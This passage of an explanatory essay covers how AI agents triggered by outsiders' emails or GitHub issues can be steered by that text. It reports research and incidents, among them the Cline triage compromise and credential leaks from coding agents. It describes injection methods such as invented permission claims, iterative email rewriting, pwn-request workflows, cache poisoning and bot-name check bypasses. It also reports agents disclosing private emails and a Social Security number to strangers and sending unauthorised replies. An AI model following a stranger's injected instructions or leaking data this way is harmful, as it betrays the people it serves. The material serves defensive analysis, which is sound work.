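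Hardy argues that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody added the licence. The same can happen to an agent. An instruction to look up whatever a customer asks about is harmless while the agent can read only a price list. If the deployer later connects the customer database, the instruction becomes dangerous even though nobody has changed its wording.

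A message-triggered agent can act as a confused deputy. Suppose a customer of the kitchenware shop asks where her parcel is but mistypes the order number, giving another customer's by mistake. The order system allows the lookup because it checks the permissions of the shop's account, which can read every order. The agent then emails her the other customer's name and address. Nobody intended harm, and all the software worked as designed. Heil (2026) points out in *Agent Governance Is a Team Sport* that an agent may have legitimate access to information although not every use or disclosure of it is appropriate.

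Tymshare's first repair would not work for the shop's agent. The company added a function that let a program "switch hats", that is, declare which of its two authorities it was using. A compiler writing debugging information could then ask for the billing file on the customer's authority, and the operating system would refuse. The shop's customer has no authority over the payment software, so an agent that acted only on her authority could never refund anything. Her refund is proper even though the agent uses the shop's power for a stranger's benefit, much as a bank clerk pays out cash from a safe that the account holder can't open.

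Hardy's compiler was wrong to use the staff's licence for any customer's purpose. The shop's agent is supposed to use staff permissions for customers, and it goes wrong only when it serves a purpose the owner did not intend, as with the refund for the old frying pan.

The agent also has more discretion than the compiler, which copied the customer's file name unchanged. If a customer asks about a parcel without giving an order number, the model may pick the wrong order even though nothing was wrong with the request.

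Hardy preferred to use capabilities, references that both identify a thing and authorise their holder to use it. The customer hands the compiler a capability for her own debugging file, so the compiler never handles a file name that it could misuse. The shop could similarly fit permissions to the sender by putting a link in each order confirmation that opens only that order. Hardy found that the switching function soon proved too limited, because some programs needed more than two authorities. He also reported that systems based on capabilities were usually smaller than the alternatives. He worked for Key Logic, which had built such a system, so he had an interest in that comparison, but his analysis of the failure doesn't depend on it.

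Giving the agent its own narrow account limits the damage a stranger's message can do, because the agent cannot disclose the owner's tax records. The message could still lead it to disclose another customer's order, because the account needs to read all orders.

### What a log has to record

Suppose the shop's owner finds a $60 refund he does not recognise. If the agent uses his credentials, the payment service's log shows his account, the amount and the time, just as it would if he had issued the refund himself. If the agent has its own account, the log at least shows that the agent issued the refund. Mynavi News reports that Microsoft records Autopilot's sign-ins and actions under the agent's own identity for this reason. In either case, the log does not show which email led to the refund or why the amount was $60.

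To establish the timing, he needs the message's identifier and arrival time, the rule that fired, and the times when the run began and the refund went through. If an employee approved the refund, he also needs the employee's name and the time of approval. Some of this is easy to lose. In Microsoft's job-application exercise, the workflow sets a record's "upload date" to the time it writes the record, which may not be when the applicant's email arrived. The record includes the applicant's address only because the maker copies that field across. If the agent opens its inbox once a day, many hours could pass between arrival and processing.

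The content is harder to reconstruct. In the notation of the previous section, the action depends on the message *m*, the set-up *S*, the shop's records *W* and chance *r*, so the log has to preserve all of them as they were at the time:

- for *m*, the payload exactly as the model received it. A table that keeps only the first 2,000 characters of an email, like the one in the exercise, could drop the sentence that mattered.
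- for *S*, the versions of the instructions, the model and the tool descriptions, together with any notes from earlier runs and the messages that led to them.
- for *W*, the values the agent read, since the price in an order record may have changed by the time anybody investigates.
- for *r*, the model's actual output and every tool call with its inputs, because running the model again may give a different result.

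With the first three, the owner can do the reruns that show how much of the content is due to the sender and how much to the model, and he can compare the results with the original choice in the recorded output.

A credential shows only that the agent was able to act, so the log also needs evidence that the action was permitted. For each tool call, the log should record the account used, who set up the connection, and which limits applied at the time. It should also record the rule the agent relied on and the facts it took to satisfy that rule. For a refund, those facts might be a delivery date twelve days earlier and a report of a cracked lid. The log should also show whether the mail system authenticated the sender's address or only received an email displaying it, though even an authenticated address doesn't establish that its owner is entitled to the refund.

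Existing products keep some of this in separate places. Microsoft's Activity page records an agent's triggers and reactions step by step. ITWeb reports that Copilot Studio also sends administrative changes, such as publishing an agent or altering its authentication, to Purview, Microsoft's service for compliance records. Conversations with users appear there as events with a reference number, but investigators must retrieve the text through a different tool. The logs omit some channels, and each organisation decides how long to keep the records. The payment service has its own log, which may contain no record of the email. An investigator can combine these records reliably only if they all carry the same identifier for the run.

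New Copilot Studio agents now have their own identities, a change ITWeb dates to May 2026, and Collab365's *Copilot Studio agents now receive Entra identities* reports that administrators can inspect the related sign-ins. But a tool that connects through the maker's account still presents the maker's credentials to the service it calls, so that service would probably record only the maker. A separate mailbox can also leave it unclear who acted. Nylas lets staff log in to an agent's mailbox and work in it alongside the agent, so a message in the sent folder could have come from either, unless the log records how each one connected.

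Complete logs accumulate customers' private messages, even from people who only asked when a parcel would arrive. A shop can reasonably delete the text of emails after some months and keep the times, amounts and account names for longer. If a customer disputes a refund after that, the owner can still show when the agent paid and through which account, but not what the customer asked for.

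## How a sender's text comes to direct the agent

The owner of the kitchenware shop needs his customers' emails to affect what the agent does. An agent that ignored everything strangers wrote would never learn that a teapot had arrived with a cracked lid, so it couldn't refund the customer. To protect the shop, he has to get the agent to use some of the contents of an email and ignore the rest.

### Requests and instructions

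The customer with the teapot reports the crack, a fact the owner's refund rule needs, and the order record supplies the delivery date. Her email changes the result of applying the rule, but not the rule itself. The customer with the eight-month-old frying pan also wanted a refund, and the agent paid because the customer told it to, even though none of the owner's rules called for a payment in response to that email.

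The agent weighed a request in the teapot case but obeyed an instruction in the frying pan case. An email's grammar doesn't reliably distinguish the two. "Please refund my teapot, the lid is cracked" is an imperative, and the agent may properly act on it. A sender who only mentions that someone at the shop has already agreed to a refund gives no command, but if the agent takes the remark as the owner's word, the sender has in effect set the rule. A better check is to treat everything in the email as a report, possibly false, of what the sender wants and believes, and then ask whether the deployer's rules still support the action.

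Prompt injection is security researchers' term for an agent treating text it reads as an instruction when the author has no authority to give one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) note in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that OWASP, a software security organisation, put it first in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. They object to the usual description, "instructions hidden in data". Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. Nothing in the email is hidden, and the only question is whether the head of department really approved it. A defence that cuts the agent off from the contents of emails would block the refund even when the approval was genuine.

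Databases had a similar problem, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation because it receives the owner's instructions and the customer's email as one sequence of text. Shapira and colleagues conclude that instructions and data are "fundamentally indistinguishable" to these systems and that prompt injection is a structural feature that nobody can fix like an ordinary bug.

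Models have some ability to tell instructions from data. Developers mark where each piece of text comes from and train models to respond differently depending on the mark, and models catch many crude injections. But the training gives no guarantee. Unlike a database, which never executes a customer's name it receives as data, a model that receives a customer's email as data usually ignores instructions in it but sometimes follows them.

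### Where a stranger's text ranks

Model developers publish documents that set out whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of October 27, 2025) assigns every instruction a level of authority, and instructions at a higher level override those below. The root level holds OpenAI's fixed rules, and the system level holds rules that OpenAI can vary between products. The developer level comes next, for the customer who builds an application on the model (for the kitchenware shop, the deployer or the platform he uses). Below it are the user level and then guidelines, which context alone can override. The model's own earlier messages, tool output, quoted text, images and file attachments have no authority, and the model should treat any instruction in them as information.

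A customer's email could end up in more than one of these places. If the agent opens the inbox with a tool, the email is tool output and has no authority. But OpenAI also lets applications put data other than end users' typed input in the user role, and unquoted text in a user message has user authority. Devaney's dealership agent receives the email through the same field that would carry a typed question. If a platform passes that field to the model as an unquoted user message, the email has user authority.

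OpenAI strongly advises developers to put untrusted text in a special block or in a structured format such as JSON, which marks where the text begins and ends. If a developer leaves out the marks, OpenAI wants the model to infer the boundaries and treat the text inside them as quoted. The model then has to guess who wrote which words.

Ranking a customer as a user shouldn't change the outcome in the frying pan case. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a model to offer cars at catalogue prices, and a user tells it to forget its instructions and sell a car for a dollar. The model is meant to refuse, because the developer outranks the user. The customer's rank matters mainly where the owner's instructions don't cover a request. Suppose the owner never considered whether the agent may write a wedding speech for a customer who asks for one. If she ranks as a user, the model should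 normally write it unless a higher-ranking instruction forbids it, explicitly or by implication. If her email has no authority, the model needs some reason in the owner's instructions to write it.

A deployer can also give authority to text that would otherwise have none. OpenAI gives the example of a shop that passes a customer's written preferences to the model and lets those preferences affect the style of replies but not the substance. If the customer asks for a thank-you line at the end of every reply and free shipping on demand, the model is meant to include the line and refuse the free shipping. The kitchenware shop's owner could likewise let customers choose the language of a reply, for instance.

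Users sometimes give a text authority implicitly. A programmer who asks a coding assistant for a new feature expects it to follow the conventions written in the project's files, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a clarification on this point among the October 2025 changes. Under the Model Spec, the model should ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask when following them might have serious side effects. If this doesn't settle the matter, it should proceed on its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its final answer.

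This advice suits a programmer at a screen. When a stranger's email starts the run, there may be nobody to ask, and the final answer goes to the stranger. If the agent flags its doubts in that answer, it reveals them to the person who may have caused them on purpose. The owner won't learn of them unless he has set up a separate way for the agent to reach him.

OpenAI has since updated the Model Spec, but its summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 changes do not mention how untrusted text ranks. They deal mostly with teenagers, false premises and the model's candour about its own limits.

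Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, names three "principals": itself, the operators who build on its service, and end users. The Decoder describes them as the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh. The shop's owner is an operator or the customer of one. It is less clear whether the woman with the teapot is an end user, since she never opened the application and may not know that it exists. If she isn't, she isn't a principal, and her wishes count only through what the owner wants done for people like her.

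Anthropic relies less on fixed rules to settle such cases. Most of *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes factors and priorities for the model to weigh, with the aim that it understands a situation well enough to work out suitable rules itself. The handling of an incoming email then depends more on how well the model understands the situation and perhaps less on how the deployer formats the payload.

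Both companies describe the behaviour they want. OpenAI says openly that its production models do not yet fully match the Model Spec.

### What agents did for people they didn't serve

The six agents in *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026) show how large the gap can be. They ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to messaging accounts, memory and tools. Each agent ran around the clock on its own isolated virtual machine. It had unrestricted access to the shell, the program for typing commands to a computer, and could rewrite its own instruction files. Four agents used the open model Kimi K2.5 and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

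Shapira and colleagues looked for counterexamples, since one documented failure is enough to prove that a vulnerability exists. They let their twenty researchers try whatever they liked and did not estimate how often attacks succeed. They described eleven cases of failure and several attempts that the agents withstood, but these counts can't be turned into a rate. The set-up was also looser than a sensible business would choose, and the software was immature, with scheduled tasks that often failed to start. An agent that can only look up orders and issue capped refunds could not have done most of what these agents did.

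In the second case, people with no authority over the agents asked them to run commands, list, create and transfer files, and show them private emails. Some of these people had no connection to the laboratory, and the owner had never mentioned them. The agents carried out most of the requests, including some that had no evident purpose and didn't benefit the owner. They mainly resisted requests that looked suspicious, such as those for their own configuration files. One researcher used blame and urgency to pressure an agent into giving him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. It then gave him the full text of nine emails that weren't his.

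The agents did not always comply with senders' requests. When a researcher asked the agent Doug to arrange a meeting with its owner, Doug became suspicious and refused, but disclosed the owner's private email address in the process. Another researcher separately asked Doug and a second agent, Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, although both had the same owner and used the same model. When the owner told them to check their email and reply to everything, they posted summaries of their recent activity in a shared channel. Doug warned Mira that the requests followed a pattern, and Mira answered that it would stop accepting such requests from that researcher. A sender who had asked only one of the agents to move the file could not have predicted how the other would respond.

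For the third case, the team set up an agent named Jarvis to manage an invented owner's mailbox, where they planted emails containing a Social Security number, bank details and medical information. Jarvis refused an outsider's direct request for the number. When the same outsider asked for the whole email, Jarvis released it unredacted, including the number.

No sensible rule explains both responses. A rule against revealing Social Security numbers would explain only the refusal, and the outsider had no right to read the owner's mail in either case. Jarvis's caution seems to have depended on how sensitive the request sounded, and a request for an email sounds ordinary. When the outsider later claimed that the bank account number was wrong and argued at length that Jarvis should correct the stored emails, Jarvis declined each time.

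Shapira and colleagues trace failures like these to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a coherent representation of whom the agent serves, whom it is dealing with, who else its actions might affect, and what it owes to each. OpenClaw's standing instructions name the owner, but the language model cannot verify that a given message comes from that person. According to the team, agents tend to satisfy "whoever is speaking most urgently, recently, or coercively".

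The cases support a weaker version of this claim. Doug's refusals depended on who was asking and on whose behalf, and the team writes that the agents showed some awareness of their loyalties. Such refusals would be hard to explain if the agents had no representation of these roles. They seem to have had one but applied it unreliably, especially when a request looked harmless. The difference matters little in practice to an inbox's owner, but it affects the remedy, since better training could plausibly make an unreliable distinction more reliable.

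### One clause of difference

To measure how often this happens, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair are identical except for one clause. In one email, the sender claims that the recipient's email assistant already has permission to act, for example under a company policy. In the other, the clause is neutral, such as a remark that an automated reply would be fine. Neither email contains the crude commands that injection filters look for.

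They first tested how well two filters from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, separated emails that claimed permission from emails that didn't. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a filter scores a random email with the claim as more suspicious than a random email without it, so 0.5 is chance. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59. These scores reflect a limitation of reading the email alone more than a defect of the two products, because a filter can't tell from the email what the user has actually permitted.

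Then they gave the emails to an assistant that could send replies, along with one of two requests from its user. One request was only to read, for example to summarise pending messages before the user went into meetings, and the other authorised replies. Ideally, the assistant would never send anything after the first request and would nearly always reply after the second. They compared Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with SecAlign 70B, a version of it trained further to resist prompt injection.

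| Share of cases in which the assistant sent an email | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|
| User asked only to read, neutral email | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| User asked only to read, email claiming permission | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| User authorised replies, neutral email | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| User authorised replies, email claiming permission | 97.7% | 99.8% |

The false claim of permission raised the rate of unauthorised sending by only about four percentage points for Llama and three for SecAlign. The larger failure was that Llama replied about half the time even when nobody had claimed permission and the user had asked only for a summary. Training against injection made this worse, with SecAlign replying far more often. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign may have learned to resist the wording typical of injections without learning to judge whether an action is appropriate.

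Some of those replies were arguably authorised. The assistant's standing instructions told it to act without asking whenever sending was appropriate, and listed "common communication norms" among the criteria. Many office workers would think it normal to confirm receipt of a contract when the sender says an automatic confirmation is fine, but the test counts every such confirmation as a violation. That doesn't excuse an 85 percent rate, but the figures partly reflect disagreement about which replies are appropriate.

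The added safety training also made the model less likely to warn its user about attacks. On 4,300 injections that people had written for an earlier public contest, both models correctly sent nothing. But the user had also asked for a warning about anything suspicious, and Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections while SecAlign, the model with the added training, flagged 54.6%.

### When the sender can keep trying

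The emails in the pairs were written once and never revised, and stronger models mostly resist such emails. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same kind of read-only task, it sent an unauthorised reply in only 0.67% of cases. They then let a second copy of the model rewrite the emails based on how the assistant had responded, with up to fifteen attempts in each of three separate series. These attacks succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, and the first email was enough in 61.4% of cases.

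In most of these successes, the assistant attributed to the user a claim that the sender had made up. When given the original email, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly said the claim came from the sender, but when given the rewritten one, it reported that the user had "explicitly stated" her permission. An attacker could practise on one assistant and then write to another, because the emails that worked best against Sonnet 4.6 also worked unchanged on other models. They succeeded in 63.3% of cases for GPT-5.4, 89.3% for GPT-5.2 and 92.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

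The attacker behind these figures had the assistant's standing instructions and a judge that explained each failure, whereas someone writing to a shop's inbox usually sees only the replies. Newer models have also come out, and OpenAI had replaced GPT-5.4 as its flagship by July 2026. Even so, the gap between 0.67% and 96.7% for the same assistant is a good reason to distrust any success rate measured with emails that nobody revised. The count *N* from the previous sections, the number of actions a sender could reach, is a better guide to what a persistent sender may achieve.

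Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested persuasion alone. They told the attacker not to invent permission and to argue only from values, such as the harm that delay might do to the user. This worked in 79.0% of scenarios against GPT-5.2 but rarely against Claude Sonnet 4.6. They advise against relying on the 79% figure because the attacker kept breaking the rule by claiming that the user had agreed.

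Two further experiments involved no trickery, so they are closer to ordinary inbox use. In one, a user permits an agent to do certain things for a particular sender, who then asks for something outside that permission. When this was the sender's first message, GPT-5.4 carried out the request 36.2% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 29.9%. When the agent had already handled between one and ten proper requests from the same sender, the rates fell to 24.5%, 24.2% and 7.0%. The agents still carried out proper requests more than 90% of the time, so they hadn't just become reluctant to act. Most people who write to a shop are writing for the first time, so its agent would often be in the first situation, where the rates were higher. Perhaps the owner could give the agent examples of requests he would grant in place of a history, but the experiment didn't test that.

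In the other, a colleague of the user forwards a message from someone outside the company and asks for something the user has authorised, such as updating a record. The colleague also asks the agent to write to the outsider, which the user has not authorised. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. After the user added that outside communication needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never wrote to the outsider, and GPT-5.2 did so in 12%. A single sentence from the deployer can evidently prevent many unauthorised messages. The kitchenware shop can't use that sentence, because writing to outsiders is the agent's job. Its owner would need a narrower rule, for instance that the agent may discuss an order only with the person who placed it.

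### How far the impossibility argument reaches

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think the idea of hidden instructions is no longer useful, and they propose replacing it with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. The theory judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. Applying it requires knowing who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it may be shared. When Jarvis refused to give out the Social Security number, it considered the kind of information but not who would receive it. The theory also covers innocent errors, such as when a customer mistypes an order number and receives a stranger's address.

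Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend it from disclosures to actions in general. They argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests, because the sender can always supply a false value that would make the action proper if it were true.

Suppose an agent could face either of two situations. In one, an action is appropriate. In the other, the action is inappropriate, but an attacker has arranged for the agent to observe exactly the same evidence. The agent can't respond differently to identical evidence, so it acts with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − *p*. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one must be a half or more.

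Two customers of the kitchenware shop might send identical emails claiming a cracked lid on a teapot that arrived twelve days ago, though only one of the lids is cracked. An agent that pays such claims 90% of the time will pay the dishonest customer nine times in ten and refuse the honest customer one time in ten. Making the agent stricter would reduce wrongful payments but increase wrongful refusals.

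The proof isn't specific to language models. A human clerk with the same two emails faces the same choice, as shops have for as long as they have given refunds. The sum also leaves out how common each situation is. If 98 of every 100 claims for a $38 teapot are honest, paying them all loses $76 to the other two, and refusing them all withholds $3,724 from customers who are owed it. The owner can't avoid the trade-off, but he can choose which kind of error he would rather accept.

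Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that the result is also conditional. They don't prove that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment, since that depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker can control and which norm decides whether an action is appropriate. If the shop asks for a photograph of the lid, the two customers no longer look alike unless the dishonest one fakes a photograph.

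A false claim of permission is easier to deal with than a false claim about a teapot, because the deployer decides what counts as permission. The owner can make it a rule to give approval only by changing the agent's settings, never by email. An emailed approval then never justifies a refund, even if he wrote it himself, so an attacker has no legitimate approval email to imitate. This is less convenient for the owner, who can no longer approve a refund by replying to a message from his phone. The model must also apply the rule every time, which the proof assumes but the experiments give little reason to expect. The owner can't make a similar rule for claims about the teapot, because only the customer has seen the lid.

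## Outside contributors and automated agents in public code repositories

The kitchenware shop is invented, and real companies seldom publish how their support inboxes work. Public code repositories provide better evidence because anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue, anyone can read the files that configure the automation, and some projects publicly explain what happened when something goes wrong. GitHub doesn't allow its own Copilot automations in public repositories, but maintainers, who look after a project and can change its code, can run other agents there through a service called GitHub Actions.

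GitHub Actions runs software in response to events in a repository. A maintainer writes a workflow, a file that lists steps and the events that start them. GitHub carries out the steps on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine. The runner may hold the project's secrets, such as the key for publishing releases. It also receives a token, a credential for reading or changing the repository.

### Which events an outsider can cause

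An outsider can open an issue, comment on one, or propose a change to the code. To propose a change, they make a fork, which is their own copy of the repository, edit it, and open a pull request asking the maintainers to adopt the edits. Each of these can start a workflow if a maintainer has written one for that event.

| Event | What happened | Can an outsider cause it? | Whose version of the workflow runs | Can the run use the project's secrets? |
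|---|---|---|---|---|
| `issues` | Someone opened or labelled an issue | Yes, by opening one | The project's | Yes |
| `issue_comment` | Someone wrote, edited or deleted a comment | Yes | The project's | Yes |
| `pull_request`, from a fork | Someone proposed a change | Yes, though a maintainer may have to approve the run | The outsider's | No |
| `pull_request_target` | Someone proposed a change | Yes, unless the project blocks the event | The project's | Yes |
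| `workflow_run` | Another workflow started or finished | Indirectly | The project's | Yes |
| `push` | Someone changed the project's own code | No | The project's | Yes |

Small actions can trigger a workflow. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, a workflow that listens for comments runs by default whenever someone adds, edits or deletes one, so an outsider can start a run by correcting a typo in a comment. GitHub also explains that if a workflow listens for both new issues and new labels, opening one issue with two labels starts three runs.

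An outsider can also trigger some events indirectly. GitHub (2020) introduced `workflow_run` so that one workflow could follow another, for example to analyse test results and post them as a comment. The second workflow has access to secrets and a token that can write to the repository, even if an outsider's pull request started the first one.

### Keeping a stranger's code away from the secrets

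Maintainers like to test a proposed change automatically before they spend time on it, which means running a stranger's code. GitHub offers two events for pull requests, and its *Securely using pull_request_target* explains how they differ.

With `pull_request`, GitHub takes the workflow file from the pull request itself, so for a fork the outsider controls both the code and the instructions for running it. GitHub therefore gives the run a read-only token and withholds the other secrets. With `pull_request_target`, GitHub takes the workflow file from the project's default branch, the main version of its code, which outsiders can't change, so it gives the run the secrets and a token that can write. This event suits jobs that need secrets or write access but don't need to run the proposed code, such as labelling the pull request.

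When an outsider opens a pull request on GitHub, it can start a `pull_request` workflow, whose steps the outsider can change but which has almost no permissions. It can also start a `pull_request_target` workflow, for which the maintainer writes the steps and grants the permissions. Both are reasonably safe as long as the outsider's code never runs with access to secrets. Maintainers remove this protection when they write a `pull_request_target` workflow that fetches and runs the proposed code, often because the tests need a private key. GitHub calls this mistake a "pwn request" and says it caused several supply-chain compromises, in which an attacker reaches many victims through software that they install.

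In 2021, GitHub began requiring a collaborator with write access (permission to change the code) to approve workflow runs on a first-time contributor's pull request (GitHub, 2021). GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* tells maintainers to inspect the changes before approving a run, and GitHub deletes runs that wait more than thirty days. The maintainer who approves a run decides when it starts, like the employee who clicks the button for each of the shop's refunds.

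GitHub tightened these rules repeatedly in 2026. In June, GitHub (2026) changed the standard step for fetching code so that it refuses to fetch a fork's proposed code in the common dangerous cases, unless the maintainer turns on an option with "unsafe" in its name. In July, GitHub began to hold suspicious runs in public repositories until someone with write access approved them, but did not disclose what makes a run suspicious, according to ilSoftware.it's *GitHub blocca Actions sospette con nuovo sistema di approvazione manuale*. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that public repositories would block the pull_request_target event from December 2, rather than November 2 as first planned, unless a maintainer allows it. In late November, the Python experts Seth Larson and Mike Fiedler were still warning that badly configured triggers could give strangers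 access to a project's secrets, as reported by Delgado (2026) in *Expertos en Python alertan de un grave fallo en GitHub*.

Most of these measures concern pull requests. The approval rule covers pull requests from forks, and GitHub says its June change doesn't block the same mistake in workflows triggered by comments. An issue seemed less dangerous than a pull request because it contains text, with no code to run. A carelessly written workflow could still paste that text into a command, but otherwise the text had little effect on the automation.

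### What an agent that reads issues changes

GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* includes an example workflow that adds the label "triage" to every new issue without using a language model. The outsider decides when the label appears and on which issue, but nothing they write changes the label, as with the shop's fixed reply.

To sort issues, somebody has to read each report, work out whether it describes a bug or a feature request, and decide who should look at it. A popular project may receive more reports than its maintainers have time to read, and an agent can do some of this work. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which connects the Claude model to GitHub Actions, can sort and label issues, review pull requests and carry out short commands that people type in comments. Microsoft adds that in more advanced set-ups such an agent can edit files and open pull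 requests.

Keeping outsiders' code away from a project's secrets offers less protection when an agent triages issues, because the issue's text has to influence what the agent does. If the agent can run shell commands, an outsider's text can lead it to run commands on the project's runner, even when the workflow fetches no code from a fork. The maintainers still control the workflow file, so a security check that looks only for outsiders' code may find nothing wrong.

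Microsoft found attempts to exploit such agents in public repositories. In one, a workflow gave an agent tools to search the repository, read its files and open a pull request. Somebody opened an issue that looked like a feature request but steered the agent, step by step, into adding harmful code to a documentation page. The agent opened a pull request with the change. The person had no permission to write to the repository and relied on the agent's permissions instead. The change could do harm only if a maintainer or an automatic rule accepted it. Microsoft believes the person was testing the method on a copy of a well-known project.

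Two features of GitHub give such a sender an advantage over a customer writing to a shop. The workflow file is public, so the sender can look up which tools the agent has and who may start it. Issues can also contain text that the model receives but GitHub's web page doesn't display, so a maintainer reading the same issue may see less of it than the agent did.

### February 2026: Cline's issue triage

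Cline is an open-source coding assistant that runs as an editor extension or a command-line program. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude analysed every new issue. They let any GitHub user trigger the workflow and gave the agent shell access, according to Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026).

Cline's triage agent had a token that let it read the repository and write to issues, but not change the code. However, its workflow shared a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps to speed up later runs, with the workflow that published Cline's nightly releases and held the publishing credentials. Someone who gained control of the triage run could plant files in the cache for the release run to pick up, a risk that could not be seen from the token's permissions alone.

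The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026. Cline didn't act on the report until he published it on February 9, and then removed the workflows within thirty minutes. Khan writes in *Clinejection* (2026) that between December 21 and February 9 anyone with a GitHub account could have taken over Cline's releases and sent malware to millions of developers. Someone else may also have noticed the flaw. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* lists test issues that an account with a name resembling GitHub's own automation opened and closed on January 31, and identifies that account as the attacker. The AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* describes the attacker as an unknown actor.

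After Khan's disclosure, Cline began replacing its credentials but deleted the wrong token for npm, the service that distributes its command-line program. The npm management page showed no active tokens, so the maintainers believed they had finished. On February 17 someone used the token that was still active to publish version 2.3.0, which was identical to the previous release except that it also installed OpenClaw, the agent software used in *Agents of Chaos*. Cline replaced the version about eight hours later.

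The stages of the attack differed in who set the timing, who supplied the content and who authorized the action. An outsider's issue determined when a triage run started and, if the attack worked as Khan described, most of its content, while the maintainers' workflow gave the agent its access. The nightly release ran on Cline's schedule, with planted files mixed into steps the maintainers had written. The publication on February 17, eight days after Cline had deleted the triage workflow, involved no agent. The attacker chose the time and the package and needed only the token. Cline had tried to revoke that token and thought it had succeeded, so the attacker was clearly using Cline's access without its permission.

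The attack caused limited harm. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads and that Microsoft observed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action* describes the downloads as 4,000 developer systems, but one computer can download a package several times, so fewer machines may well have been affected. Rizwan says OpenClaw is legitimate software that poses no security risk, and that Cline's audit found no stolen user data and no other unauthorised release. This is the company's own assessment, and even if it is right, most people would want to decide for themselves whether to install software that can give an agent so much access.

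Cline removed its AI triage workflows and stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials. It replaced long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific workflow run. Staff must now test that an old credential no longer works instead of relying on a management page. Rizwan concludes that giving a model shell access in a workflow that reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". This is only slightly exaggerated for Cline's set-up, since the model might have refused some requests.

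### April 2026: "Comment and Control"

SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reported that the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, had shown that prompt injection in text on GitHub could make three agents leak credentials. The three were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. Guan called the method "Comment and Control", a pun on "command and control", the channel through which attackers direct machines they have taken over.

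Outsiders had different degrees of control over when each of the three coding agents ran. Claude Code Security Review examines pull requests, and the researchers put a prompt injection in a pull request's title. The agent then posted its own API key, the credential for the model provider's service, as a comment. But *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that GitHub doesn't expose secrets to pull requests from forks by default. The attack therefore needs a more permissive set-up, such as a workflow that uses `pull_request_target`, or an attacker who already has some access to the project.

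The event itself gave Google's agent no such protection, because the agent can work on issues. According to a copy of Guan's post on ThreatCluster, the agent's prompt included the issue's title and body, and the agent published its own key. If a project lets such a workflow run on anyone's issues, an outsider decides when it runs and supplies most of the content. The project's maintainers provide the key and can revoke it.

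GitHub's Copilot agent starts when somebody assigns it an issue, so an outsider who wrote the issue has to wait for that person to act. The outsider's text still shaped what the agent did, and the assigner may not have seen all of it if the page hid some. GitHub had also filtered the credentials available to the model, scanned its output for secrets and restricted its network access. Guan reports that he bypassed all three protections.

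The researchers demonstrated these leaks and reported them to the three vendors, which all paid them rewards, including $1,337 from Google. According to The Register, as relayed by Claw Times, none of the vendors published a security advisory or issued a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Without an advisory, maintainers can't easily find out what the vendors changed or whether the version in their own repository is still vulnerable.

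### June 2026: accounts with bot names

By default, only people with write access to a repository can trigger Anthropic's action, but Cline's maintainers had chosen to let anyone trigger it. In June 2026 the press reported a flaw in the write-access check. RyotaK, a researcher at the security company GMO Flatt Security, had reported it to Anthropic in January.

The check let through any account whose name ended in "[bot]". GitHub adds this ending to the accounts of GitHub Apps, which are programs that act on the site under their own identity. The developers had assumed that an administrator had installed any App that acted in a repository. But anyone can register an App, install it in their own repository and have it open an issue in any public repository. One of the action's two modes also checked that the account belonged to a human, but the other, called agent mode, did not.

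GitHub had correctly identified the sender as an App, but the check wrongly treated the type of account as proof of what its holder could ask for. There was good reason to admit some bots, because projects use them for routine work. Dependabot, for example, proposes updates to the outside software a project relies on. The check should have verified which bot had sent the message and who had given it access.

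Once past the check, an attacker could use prompt injection to obtain credentials with write access to the project. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic's own repository for the action ran the same kind of workflow, so a successful attack there could have spread to every project that used the action. RyotaK proved the method only in his own test repositories, and there is no public sign that anybody used it against a real project. Anthropic fixed the main flaw within four days of his report and made further changes during the spring. It rated the problems 7.8 out of 10 for severity and paid him $4,800. Version 1.0.94 of the action contains the fixes.

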